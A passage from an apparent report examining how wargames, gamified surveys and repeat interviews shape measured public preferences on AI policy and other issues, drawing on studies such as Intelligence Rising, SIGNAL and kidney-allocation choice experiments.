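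The organisers also steer the play. Moderators called game masters, usually experts on the topic, mark cards as "super interesting" and bring players together. *NPS researchers challenge citizen scientists to 'Change the Game'* (Stewart, 2014) includes an example from Rebecca Law, who trains game masters. In a game on piracy, a player suggested using public shame to deter pirates, and a game master who liked the idea put that player in touch with someone already exploring the issue.

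### From cards to themes

A thousand players would have been a lot for MMOWGLI. None of the five early games that Brutzman lists had that many:

| Game | Players | Idea cards | Action plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy, May to July 2011 | 832 | 5,142 | 28 |
| Piracy, 7–9 November 2011 | 920 | 5,608 | 18 |
| Piracy, 10–13 November 2011 | 413 | 4,228 | 22 |
| Energy, May 2012 | 561 | 5,121 | 37 |
| Piracy, first 40 days from June 2012 | 115 | 432 | 8 |

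The organisers invited 7,500 people to the two games of November 2011, but only 12% played in the first and under 6% in the second. Turnout was much higher for the energy game, which drew 561 players from 797 invitations.

Maritime Singularity attracted players from around the world. Afterwards the organisers drew themes from the cards about how the Navy could adjust to rapid technological change, and a follow-up workshop developed three concepts further. Their account of the results focuses on teams of people and AI systems and how much complexity a hierarchy can handle.

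These themes closely follow the organisers' own worries, which is unsurprising given how they presented the problem. According to the game's blurb, which Petite quoted for the technology site Digital Trends, the Navy could ride a "tidal wave of change" or be crushed by it, and "There is no middle ground." Players could argue on a card that governments should prevent such machines, or that the singularity was a fantasy. But the organisers asked how the Navy should adapt, so many cards about adapting are little evidence that players preferred adaptation to prevention.

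### Cards are not votes

In MMOWGLI, unlike in a survey, nobody has to respond to any particular card. Suppose 40 of 600 players post cards saying a human should approve every shot an AI weapon fires. The other 560 may agree and see no need to repeat it, may disagree, or may never have seen the cards, so support among the players could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. Polis has gaps too, but it records whether each person who saw a statement agreed with it.

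The points don't solve this problem. They reward cards that get reactions, including objections, so an outrageous card that provokes ten rebuttals may earn more points than a sensible one that people read, agree with and leave alone. In Polis, ten objections would lower a statement's score. MMOWGLI's scoring also takes some account of how other players rate a card, but a player who wants to lead the rankings still has a good reason to be provocative.

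Active players also count for more. In the 2011 games, the average player posted between six and ten cards, but such averages don't show how evenly the cards were spread among players. One person with twenty contributions has as much presence in the record as twenty people with one each, so counting contributions measures effort as well as opinion.

Organisers can narrow the range of ideas further by choosing the questions. The local news site Lexleader describes a ten-day MMOWGLI game for a naval aviation centre in which game masters posed 80 strategic questions, eight a day. Roughly 6,000 people were invited and more than 600 played, writing 5,455 cards in response. A concern that didn't fit any of the 80 questions would have been less likely to come up.

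None of this is a fault if the Navy only wants ideas. Brutzman roughly estimates that wargames produce common knowledge about 80% of the time, unusual but unusable ideas about 15%, and "golden nuggets" between 1% and 3%. On those figures, nearly everything that even a good game produces is discarded. The Navy ran the game hoping to find the kind of rare answer that a pollster would treat as a curiosity because only 1% of people gave it.

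### Playing a government or an AI company

In Intelligence Rising, players divide into teams that represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024, typically with 8 to 12 players.

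Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and decides what its AI researchers should work on. It can keep either decision secret. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have done, and then the facilitator uses judgement and dice to work out the results of all the moves together.

Teams have a budget and three kinds of power: soft (influence), hard (military force) and cyber. Research moves them along a "technology tree" with two branches, one for AI that models language and the world, the other for AI that learns by acting in complex environments. The fourth and highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches it can deploy its system, and whether the system is safe depends partly on a dice roll.

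Teams generally spied on each other from the start and often stole AI secrets near the end, which could overturn the race in one turn. Governments mostly reacted to problems that AI had already caused. Global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing the race. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. When games ended well, it was almost always because rivals had coordinated.

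### Results that come from the rules

Some of these patterns reflect the designers' choices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, and they report that companies outpaced governments in most games. Players could have prevented this, so the result is some evidence that they found it hard to think ahead. But a designer who believed that regulators usually keep up would have written different rules and might well have seen a different pattern.

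The facilitators' rulings have a similar effect. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, facilitators usually make it pass an extra test, such as a legal challenge or a dice roll representing opposition in Congress. They make nationalisation much easier in China. That is a reasonable reading of the two political systems, but it partly explains why full nationalisation is rarer in the United States in these games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments explore nationalisation early in case regulation fails. The games can illustrate that argument but are weak evidence for it, because the same people decided how well nationalisation would work.

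The technology tree also steers players toward particular concerns. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected, partly to show players that it could surprise them and partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. To their dismay, the faster pace turned out to be more accurate. But a game that reaches transformative AI within a few turns will make almost any group worry about it. Players tended to discuss privacy, disinformation and bias in early turns and catastrophic risks later. A survey of players' views on AI risks taken right after the last turn would probably find more concern about catastrophe than one taken after the first.

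The limit of two policy actions per turn also affects what players choose. They rarely gave priority to audits of AI companies, although audits were popular in the University of Maryland's surveys. A team that uses an action on audits has only one left for everything else, whereas survey respondents could approve of audits without giving anything up.

### A move is not a preference

In almost all the games, facilitators asked the team about to release transformative AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever chose to wait, even though many of the players knew about AI safety and had spent the game talking about its importance. Some groups paused earlier, before anyone had developed transformative AI, and those pauses often prevented a disaster.

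These players could still support safety rules, as a simple invented example shows. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to deploy a system now or wait a year for more tests. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other company faces the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 3 | 0 |
| We deploy | 4 | 1 |

Deploying earns a company one more point whatever its rival does, so both companies deploy and each gets 1. If both had waited, each would have got 3, so the players of both companies have reason to support a law that makes everyone wait. Counting their moves would suggest unanimous support for deployment, even though all of them might vote for the law.

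Intelligence Rising creates a similar conflict without a table of payoffs, by giving each team its own conditions for winning and setting conditions under which everyone loses. When a player deploys a risky system, the record of the game doesn't show whether she was reckless, believed the system was safe enough, or had no good alternative because of the race. The last would be a reason to want regulation.

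In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this could reflect the players' personal beliefs or a cynical attempt to gain soft power, but they cannot tell which.

Roles cause a further problem when people play someone they know little about. The players, who came mostly from Europe and the United States, generally portrayed China's government as at least as careful about AI safety as America's, and steadier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that players' confidence in a role indicates accuracy, and note that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. This portrayal is best understood as showing how Western players interested in AI safety imagine China's government. It is not evidence of what officials in Beijing would do, still less of what the Chinese public wants.

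### Who played, and what the facilitators could observe

Neither Maritime Singularity nor Intelligence Rising recruited a representative sample of the public. The Navy took volunteers for Maritime Singularity. Intelligence Rising spread by word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Twenty-one games were in Britain and seven in the United States, and none of the listed locations was in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the players as mostly young, educated and affluent.

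They acknowledge other limits. The three facilitators also designed the game, and they wrote the paper with one colleague who had not run any games. The facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. They had also exchanged notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The game gives the leading roles to giant companies, although smaller firms such as OpenAI made many of the advances of the period.

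The paper reports that playing can change people's beliefs a great deal, for example by making them take rapid AI progress seriously or appreciate the importance of cybersecurity. This may be true, but the evidence is the facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. The paper gives no measurements from before and after play, though it says a separate study with surveys and interviews is under way. Even a measured change would need careful interpretation, because one of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and players could become more worried without becoming better informed.

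### Choosing the better story

Players may also choose whatever makes the game more interesting. *Rushes*, a Microsoft dataset by Xu, Leandro and colleagues, contains 44,226 choices made by 8,167 people in six interactive stories that an AI generated as they played. Each decision was a forced choice from a short list of options, like those in the Moral Machine. The researchers call what they measured "engagement preferences", which is a sensible name because someone may have a character betray a friend just to see what happens next.

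The choices were far from random, but they revealed little about individual players. Guessing that everyone would pick the most popular option was right 36.4% of the time, and a statistical method that also estimated each player's tastes was right 37.7% of the time. If players had mostly been acting on firm personal values, their other choices should have improved the predictions more. But the average player made only about five choices, which left little data for estimating individual tastes.

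Xu and colleagues' stories show only a risk of distortion, because they were not a consultation on AI rules. The risk seems real for a game such as Intelligence Rising, where stealing a rival's research is more entertaining than negotiating a schedule of inspections. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events in the games. Some of it was surely good strategy, since stolen research helps a team win, but it is impossible to tell from the facilitators' notes which thefts were strategic and which were for drama. An organiser could get some idea by asking players afterwards why they made a move and whether they would want the real organisation to do the same.

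### What a questionnaire would leave out

The people who run these games mostly defend them as a way to discover things. Law says in *How Gamification Can Break Down Bureaucracy and Address Real World Problems* that MMOWGLI's sponsors received "outlier ideas" that traditional methods would not have given them. She helped design the games, so her claim would be more convincing with a comparison to an ordinary suggestion box, but it is plausible. An expert writing a questionnaire alone will miss some options that several hundred people might think of.

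Role-play makes participants deal with opponents' reactions. A survey respondent can ask for more safety research from AI companies without considering that a rival might steal the finished model and skip the safety work. In Intelligence Rising, this happened to teams that had played carefully for hours. They learned that a safety rule may achieve little without a security rule, a connection that separate survey questions would probably not reveal.

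The designers also added a mechanism to represent computing power after a participant asked for one, because the issue had become so contentious. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan's chip factories.

The facilitators also changed their minds. After repeatedly watching one side attack the other to avoid living under its rival's AI, they came to believe that a good outcome often depends on a prior agreement that whoever builds transformative AI first will leave other states their independence and values. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that such an agreement protected Western countries. The reactions of three facilitators and their mostly expert players don't show whether the public would accept this bargain. But few pollsters would have thought to ask about it, and one could now put it to a random sample, along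 with the obvious objection that the winner might break its promise.

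## The same question asked in a game and in a survey

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw what players did in a simulated race to build advanced AI, but not how the same people would have answered a survey. Experiments on nuclear weapons, wastewater, energy and climate policy have compared games with surveys more directly. They are only indirect evidence about AI rules, but they show how far a game can change people's answers, and sometimes which feature of the game causes the change.

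### SIGNAL: nuclear weapons in a game and in a survey

Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Leaders may be more tempted to use such weapons because they would kill fewer civilians, or the weapons may deter attacks because a threat to use them is easier to believe. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) studied the question in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, using an online game called SIGNAL and a survey.

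Three people play SIGNAL in a web browser, each running an invented country on a map of tiles. Two of the countries, Green and Purple, have nuclear weapons, and Orange does not. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only large weapons, which each permanently destroy six tiles. In another 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one tile and a weapon whose electromagnetic pulse disables one tile's infrastructure.

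A game has up to five rounds. In each round, players put tokens on tiles to show where they might act, and place cards face down to prepare actions. They can bluff, but preparing a card uses up a token. They then take turns in random order, carrying out whichever prepared actions they choose, and finally collect income and update their scores. Players can win without starting a war. They compete for the highest score on three goals: building towns, cities and bases; gathering resources; and losing as little territory as possible.

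The 1,275 players came from a social science laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley; Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay; and a convenience sample of people the researchers could easily reach.

In the survey, 208 people advised the leader of an invented state through three crises. A rival planned a military base in a nearby country, then an unknown attacker launched a cyber attack, and finally the state faced a nuclear threat. Both the respondent's state and the rival had either large weapons only or all three kinds, as in the game. Respondents could recommend any number of responses.

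Reddie and Goldblum report their results as log odds, which convert to a percentage with the formula

p = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

In the survey, x is −0.722 for respondents with only large weapons, which gives 33%. The smaller weapons add 1.316, which raises x to 0.594 and the percentage to 64%. The same conversion gives the other figures in the table:

| | Large weapons only | Smaller weapons too |
|---|---|---|
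| Games with any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Survey respondents who recommended any nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Games with use of large weapons | 71% | 69% |
| Survey respondents who recommended using large weapons | 33% | 20% |

Making smaller weapons available almost doubled the share of survey respondents who recommended nuclear use, but made practically no difference in the game. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. Allowing for sampling error, the survey results are consistent with odds of nuclear use 2.1 to 6.6 times higher, and the game results with odds anywhere from a third lower to 57% higher. In both settings people seem to have used smaller weapons in place of some large ones, but the drop in the use of large weapons is statistically significant only in the survey.

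Reddie and Goldblum also analyse the 850 nuclear-armed players individually and again find that the smaller weapons made almost no difference. The published figures are exactly what one would get by counting each game twice, once for Green and once for Purple, so this analysis does not independently confirm the first.

### Why neither result is automatically the true one

The game may not explain the difference, because much else differed too. Nobody randomly assigned people to play or to answer the survey, so the two groups may already have had different views. The survey also counts one person's advice, while a game counts as nuclear if either of two players uses a nuclear weapon in any round. Even if each player had only a 48% chance of doing so, 73% of games would go nuclear.

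The list of options probably matters most, because respondents with smaller weapons had more nuclear options to choose from and could add one to their recommendations without giving anything up. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only respondents whose first choice was nuclear, the shares were about 9% with large weapons only and 15% with the smaller ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the survey's effect therefore came from people who recommended a small nuclear strike but not as their first choice. In the game, players had to pay to prepare a strike, and a live opponent could retaliate.

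In *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023) suggest two reasons why the game showed no effect. The first is that Green and Purple were equally armed. The two sides were equally armed in the survey too, so this cannot explain why the results differed. The second is that having nuclear weapons at all matters more than what kind they are. This is consistent with the game's result, but the survey result then needs another explanation, such as the longer list.

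Survey respondents faced no retaliation, so there is good reason to doubt that they would have acted on their own advice. But the game was hardly realistic either, since players used nuclear weapons in almost three-quarters of games and no government has used one in war since 1945. The game is better evidence of how people compete for points against a rival who can retaliate, while the survey is better evidence of which responses they would be willing to present to a leader.

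The two methods also gave different results on which groups are more hawkish. In the survey, people aged 30 or over were less likely to recommend nuclear use, and moderates and conservatives were more likely to. Neither pattern appeared in overall nuclear use in the game, and players used large weapons less in games with more moderates and conservatives. In the game, women were less likely than men to use nuclear weapons first, but the survey showed no significant difference between the sexes.

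### A wastewater questionnaire with and without a story

A gamified survey keeps a survey's questions and adds a story, characters or other game elements. If people answer the two versions differently, the game elements are more likely to be the cause than they were in SIGNAL, where almost everything changed at once. Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2023), in *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, tried this with a real decision about renewing wastewater systems in rural Switzerland. The decision had six options, from repairing the local treatment plant to treating wastewater in people's homes, and ten objectives, and no option could fully meet all ten.

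Respondents weighted the objectives using the "swing" method. They imagined every objective at its worst level and picked the one they would most like to raise to its best. That objective got 100 points, and they scored the others relative to it. If three objectives get 100, 60 and 40 points, dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

In the gamified version, respondents ran for mayor of a town called New Waterton after a wastewater scandal in a neighboring town. Ten animal-like citizens each championed one objective, and ambient music played. Both versions described the objectives and options in exactly the same words. Half of the respondents in each version also got a consistency check, which calculated their weights by a second method that had them trade one objective against another. They then saw both sets of weights and could revise their answers.

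The final sample of 769 people from German-speaking Switzerland matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Aubert and colleagues left out anyone who already knew a lot about wastewater. They ran the plain versions in spring 2021 and the gamified ones that autumn, so respondents did not all answer under the same conditions.

People learned something in every version, but not much. On a ten-point test about the objectives, scores rose by 1.5 points on average. They rose by about half a point more with the story and 0.4 points more with the consistency check. Which version people got explained less than 2% of the differences between them. Those who got the check felt they had learned less, although they scored slightly better.

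Even the small advantage of the story may come from who stayed to the end:

| Version | Started | In final sample | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 375 | 211 | 44% |
| Plain, with check | 459 | 201 | 56% |
| Story | 411 | 186 | 55% |
| Story, with check | 849 | 171 | 80% |

A server crash during the gamified survey caused some of these losses, and the researchers removed a few careless respondents. But some people wrote that they had quit because the format trivialised an important subject. *Gamified online surveys*, by Aubert, Scheidegger and Schmid, reports a companion experiment with the same four versions and a final sample of 785 people. Its losses were similar, from 53% for the plain version to 79% for the story with the check. Some of those who left said choosing an avatar and a name seemed "unsafe and not serious".

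Supporters of gamified surveys hope that a story will keep people interested through a long questionnaire. In the companion experiment, adding a story made the survey slightly more playful and sociable, but which version people took explained only 1 to 5% of the differences in how they experienced it. Aubert and colleagues assume that the preferences they collected are representative because each group matched the population in age and gender, but this is optimistic given that four out of five people left one version.

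### What happened to the weights

The story had no clear effect on the quality of the preferences. Respondents rated how well their answers reflected their personal preferences at 4.0 out of 5 in both the plain and the gamified versions. Aubert and colleagues also looked for two suspicious patterns, nearly equal weights for all ten objectives and nearly all the weight on a single one, and found that the story made little difference to either. However, they did not compare which objectives received the most weight in each version, so the story could have moved people towards saving energy, for example, without affecting either pattern.

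The consistency check had a more visible effect. Only 2 of the 397 people without it gave weights with a suspicious pattern, compared with 40 of the 372 who had it, a difference far too large to be luck. In 34 of those 40 cases, all ten objectives had nearly equal weights. Some respondents may have decided on reflection that everything mattered equally, but others may have evened out their answers to get through a tiring task. Aubert and colleagues' regression does not show the check to be a significant cause, probably because one version had no suspicious answers, which makes that kind of regression unreliable.

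The weight someone gives to a consideration should also depend on how much the options differ on it. Suppose the options differ in cost by 50 francs a year per household, and someone gives cost half as much weight as clean rivers. If the difference were 100 francs and nothing else changed, the weight she gives cost should about double, to equal that of clean rivers. People often give cost nearly the same weight in both cases, a mistake called range insensitivity.

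Aubert, Lienert and von Helversen (2022), in *Gamified environmental multi-criteria decision analysis*, tested whether a game could correct this by drawing attention to the ranges. Their 174 participants learned about the objectives both with and without the game, but they did not adjust their weights enough in either version. They found the game more entertaining, but it did not make their trade-offs more accurate.

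### Who plays and who finishes

The game Ensured Energy started with a much better sample. The researchers used addresses from the Swiss statistical office to invite 6,000 randomly selected residents aged 18 to 75 by post to take a survey on energy policy. Simpson, Jones and colleagues (2025, *Ensured Energy*) randomly divided the 2,025 respondents into two groups. One group was to play the game halfway through the survey, and the other could play it after finishing.

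Players manage Switzerland's energy supply over about 30 years, divided into ten turns. They can build or expand power plants, import electricity and propose policies, which the public may reject. They also have to deal with cold spells and heat waves. They have a fixed budget, and to reach the next turn they must supply enough energy for both summer and winter.

Of the 1,018 people asked to play the game during the survey, only 287 (28%) played at least seven turns. These and other committed players had a median age of 40, compared with 51 for everyone else. They were also somewhat more likely to be men, to lean left and to worry about the climate. Simpson and colleagues concede that the game probably failed to reach the people who would have gained most from it. It also did not work on smartphones, which many people tried to use.

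Of the 1,018 people asked to play the game first, 267 (26%) never completed the second part, while all 1,007 people in the other group did. These figures suggest that the game put more people off the survey than the "relatively few" the paper says it did.

Low take-up makes it hard to measure how a game affects opinions. Comparing players with non-players would be misleading, because players were already younger and more concerned about the climate. The fair comparison is between everyone asked to play and everyone in the other group, but it dilutes the effect. If playing raised support for wind power by 10 points among the 28% who played properly and had no effect on the rest, support across the group would rise by only 2.8 points. With about 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is over 4 points, so the effect on players would have to be about 15 points for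 the researchers to be confident it was real.

### The United Nations climate vote

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used games mainly to reach people. In its online game Mission 1.5, launched in 2020, players act as government leaders trying to keep global warming to 1.5°C. They learn about a policy area, such as energy or farming, then vote for the policies they want their real government to adopt. *Mission 1.5*, a page by the UN information office UNRIC, reports that 1.25 million players voted in a trial version.

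UNDP then put the same questions into advertisements in popular phone games such as Angry Birds. *Peoples' Climate Vote Results* (Flynn, Yamasumi and colleagues, 2021) reports that 1.22 million people in 50 countries answered between October and December 2020. Researchers at Oxford used official statistics to weight the answers. Overall, 64% of people considered climate change an emergency. Weighting by education mattered most, because education was the strongest predictor of whether someone held that view.

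Flynn and colleagues call this a "random sample" with an average margin of error of 2 points. Neither description is right, because the respondents happened to be playing a phone game and chose to answer an advertisement. As with the Moral Machine's players, weighting and large numbers cannot correct for this. In some countries, the organisers could not get enough answers from older or less educated people to weight the results at all.

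The choice of game can make the sample even narrower. Griffiths, Ower and colleagues worked with UNDP to place a climate survey in a single game, SMITE (*Gaming as a Medium for the Expression of Citizens' Views*, 2025). Most of the data came from men aged 18 to 35 and from people in the United States, so they recommend using a wider variety of games.

For the 2024 edition, UNDP replaced the advertisements with telephone interviews. According to UNDP's *How the Vote Works*, computers dialled random mobile numbers, with quotas for age, gender and education, and interviewers worked in 87 languages. The polling firm GeoPoll made 1.9 million calls and completed 73,765 interviews. The response rate was 6.8%, so the people who agreed to talk may still differ from those who did not. But random dialling gives almost everyone with a phone some chance of being invited, whether or not they play games,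 so the 2024 sample is probably more representative than the first edition's, though it is about a sixteenth the size.

UNDP's *80 percent of people globally want stronger climate action by governments* warns against comparing the two editions because both the method and the questions changed. If UNDP had repeated a few of the old questions by phone, it could have estimated how much the advertisements had distorted the answers. Comparing votes from Mission 1.5 with votes from the advertisements might also show whether acting as a leader changes people's choices, since the questions were the same. But the Mission 1.5 players had chosen to play a climate game, so they probably already cared more about the subject.

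### Changing only the name

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on how a game's name affects players. Pairs of Stanford students played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each could cooperate with or betray the other. They faced the same conflict as the two AI companies deciding whether to wait for more tests. The researchers told some students that they were playing the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game", and kept everything else the same. In the first round, about two-thirds cooperated in the Community Game and about one-third in the Wall Street Game.

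Dormitory staff had predicted which students would cooperate, but their predictions were almost useless. The game's name affected cooperation far more than the player's reputation did. The samples were small, but a second study with Israeli trainee pilots had similar results.

Later experiments confirmed the effect and narrowed down its cause. *Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) also found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference disappeared when the players moved one after the other or when only one of them had a choice. In *Do People Care about Social Context?* (2013), Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues asked people to divide money with a partner who had no say, and the name again made no difference. These results suggest that the name changes what players expect from each other more than what they want, and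 that players who hear "Wall Street" protect themselves because they expect betrayal.

### Five sources of bias

A game can influence answers through its label, the roles it assigns, its scoring, its story and the moves it allows. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

The evidence is cleanest for labels, because researchers changed only the name. The effect probably applies mostly to games in which players have to guess what others will do. If an organiser calls an exercise "The AI Race", players may break agreements first because they expect their rivals to break them, even if they would all prefer a binding treaty.

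Giving people a role can make them stop answering for themselves. In the wastewater experiment, some respondents playing a candidate for mayor forgot that the researchers wanted their own preferences and tried to mediate between the citizens. In written comments, 7.3% of respondents given the story raised conflicting opinions or whether the public would accept a new system, compared with 1.5% of those not given it. Aubert and colleagues welcome this as a sign that people were learning about others' views. That is useful in a classroom, but a pollster would have mistaken respondents' guesses about what their neighbours would tolerate for their own preferences. Respondents got the role, story and characters together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the change.

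The best clue to the effect of scoring is how SIGNAL ended. Players knew which round was the last, and nobody could retaliate after it. In games with only large weapons, leaving out the final round lowers the share with nuclear use from 73% to 61%, so in about one game in eight, nobody used a nuclear weapon until that round. Some of these attacks might have happened in any additional round, but others were probably last attempts to gain points. Reddie and Goldblum did not vary the scoring, and suggest that other researchers test different conditions for winning.

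The evidence that a story distorts preferences is weak. New Waterton put some people off, and those who stayed learned slightly more, but the quality of their answers did not clearly change. Ensured Energy could be a better test, because some players were told in the opening text to concentrate on keeping up the energy supply and others to manage the move to renewables. Simpson and colleagues have not yet reported whether these different instructions changed what players built.

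Limiting the available moves can change the results greatly, as the Moral Machine showed by forcing a choice between two groups of victims. In SIGNAL's survey, a longer list of weapons may have been enough to double support for nuclear use. Ensured Energy limits players more subtly. They cannot build new nuclear reactors, although halfway through the game they get a question about bringing nuclear power back. A policy to allow more solar power in the Alps has an 80% chance of public approval, while one to allow larger wind parks has only 50%. A player who builds solar panels may therefore prefer them, or may have noticed that they are easier to get approved.

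### How far the evidence applies to AI

The findings on available moves carry over most easily to AI rules, because leaving out an option or making it harder to choose can distort answers on any subject. The limit on actions in Intelligence Rising, for example, may have distorted choices about audits. Labels should matter too, since AI games often depend on whether a rival will keep its word.

The size of these effects does not carry over to AI. Wastewater, like AI, is a technical subject that few people have thought about, but it provokes much less fear and political loyalty, and choosing a treatment plant doesn't involve outguessing an opponent. SIGNAL does involve rivals, but it is about nuclear weapons, which people have dreaded for eighty years. The direction of an effect could also change. The smaller weapons mattered more in the survey than in the game, but a new option for AI companies,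 such as releasing a model to a few approved customers, might well matter more in a game with impatient rivals than in a survey.

Range insensitivity is the finding most likely to recur, because it appeared both with and without the game. Surveys on AI rules have mostly left out how much a safety rule would delay innovation. Stating the delay may not be enough if people give innovation the same weight however long the delay is, and putting the question inside a story is unlikely to fix that.

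## Asking the same people again

A person may answer the same question differently a few days later, even if its format hasn't changed. Test-retest reliability is the degree to which people repeat their answers. Researchers can measure it only by asking the same people again, which few studies of AI rules have done. Some of the most careful work comes from researchers who want AI systems to learn moral preferences from people's choices.

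### Ten sessions on who gets a kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Developers could use such answers to train software that helps hospitals decide, but they usually ask each person only once. The researchers invited participants to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, but the researchers changed the patients' positions and the order of their features so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

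In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their weight. The researchers analysed answers from 52 of the 82 people who joined, leaving out those who answered fewer than 300 of the 600 questions. Three of the repeated pairs of patients had an obvious choice and three were contentious.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who chose patient A in eight sessions out of ten scores 80%. Average stability was at least 99% for each of the three obvious pairs, but only 86% to 88% for the contentious ones. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

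This measure makes people look steadier than an ordinary two-interview survey would. A person with stability s gives two different answers with probability 2s(1 − s). For one contentious pair, the average stability was 0.864 and the standard deviation 0.144, so the average chance of two different answers was

2 × (0.864 − 0.864² − 0.144²) ≈ 0.19

A pollster who interviewed these people twice would therefore see about 19% of them switch, although they departed from their usual answer only 14% of the time. The measure also overstates the consistency of people with no view. Someone who tossed a coin each of the 20 times a pair came up would score about 59% for consistency on average, because whichever patient they picked more often would count as their usual choice.

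On the same pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, so haste doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Departures were more common when a person's other choices implied that she valued the two patients about equally. Some participants may have been indifferent, and an indifferent person can pick a different patient on another day without contradicting herself. If the same holds for AI rules, answers will be least stable where people see good reasons on both sides, which is also where a government most needs guidance.

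A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range. It invited people to five sessions up to three days apart. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. But only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three or more sessions. People who found the task tedious had probably left by then, so answers in the full group may well have been less stable.

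### Switching without a change of mind

Random slips can produce a surprising amount of switching. Suppose 1,000 people each have a fixed view on whether companies should need a licence to train powerful AI models, but answer against that view 10% of the time because they misread the question or click too quickly. Two answers from the same person agree if both are right or both are slips:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

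So 180 of the 1,000 people appear to switch, although nobody has changed their mind.

The slip rate can also be calculated from how often people repeat their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI replies and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, which is what a slip rate of 20% would produce (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). This estimate is rough because participants could also call the replies "about the same". Agreement was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight, so asking people how strongly they hold their answers could help pollsters spot some unstable ones.

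Slips can be larger when people give scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that one person rating conversations for AI training had scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. One example is little evidence of how common this is, but anyone's opinion of a greeting is unlikely to change that much.

Slips also distort totals. If 80% of people truly support a licence and everyone gives the opposite answer by mistake 10% of the time, a poll will find 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% support. On a yes-or-no question, such errors pull the result towards 50% unless opinion is evenly divided, so a poll may understate a large majority.

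A third interview helps to separate slips from real changes. If the 180 apparent switchers each slipped in one of the first two interviews, with either equally likely, about 90 would return to their first answer in the third. If all 180 had really changed their minds, about 162 would repeat their second answer, assuming the same slip rate. Comparing different intervals between interviews also helps, since slips should cause as much switching after a day as after a month, while real changes build up over time.

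### Looking for drift

Keswani and colleagues checked whether differences built up over time. They fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for thousands of new pairs. Predictions from two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). This suggests that some people's way of deciding drifted, but that the time between sessions explains very little of the variation.

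Models fitted to different sessions will disagree somewhat even if the person never changes, because 60 choices are too few to pin down how someone decides. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this effect by simulating participants who followed a fixed rule. In their larger study, models of the same simulated participant agreed 89% of the time across sessions, compared with 80% for real participants. More than half of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from the method. Even so, models of the same real person agreed only slightly more often than models of two different people, which agreed 73% of the time.

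Keswani and colleagues then split their participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models. This produced 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and about 50 in each mixed group. A median split labels about half of the participants unstable however steady they are, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is.

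The steadiest people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or grown tired and simplified the task. People who were unstable in both their answers and their models kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. They also tended to answer faster than people whose answers varied but whose models stayed the same.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why a person changed their answer, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Measuring stability more precisely does not replace asking for reasons. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, added a stability score to models trained on data from a similar kidney survey. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, rising for some types of model and falling for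 others.

### Months after a deliberative poll

Two American deliberative polls on subjects other than AI included follow-up surveys months later. For America in One Room, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. Researchers surveyed them again ten months later, along with a control group that had started with 844 people. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*

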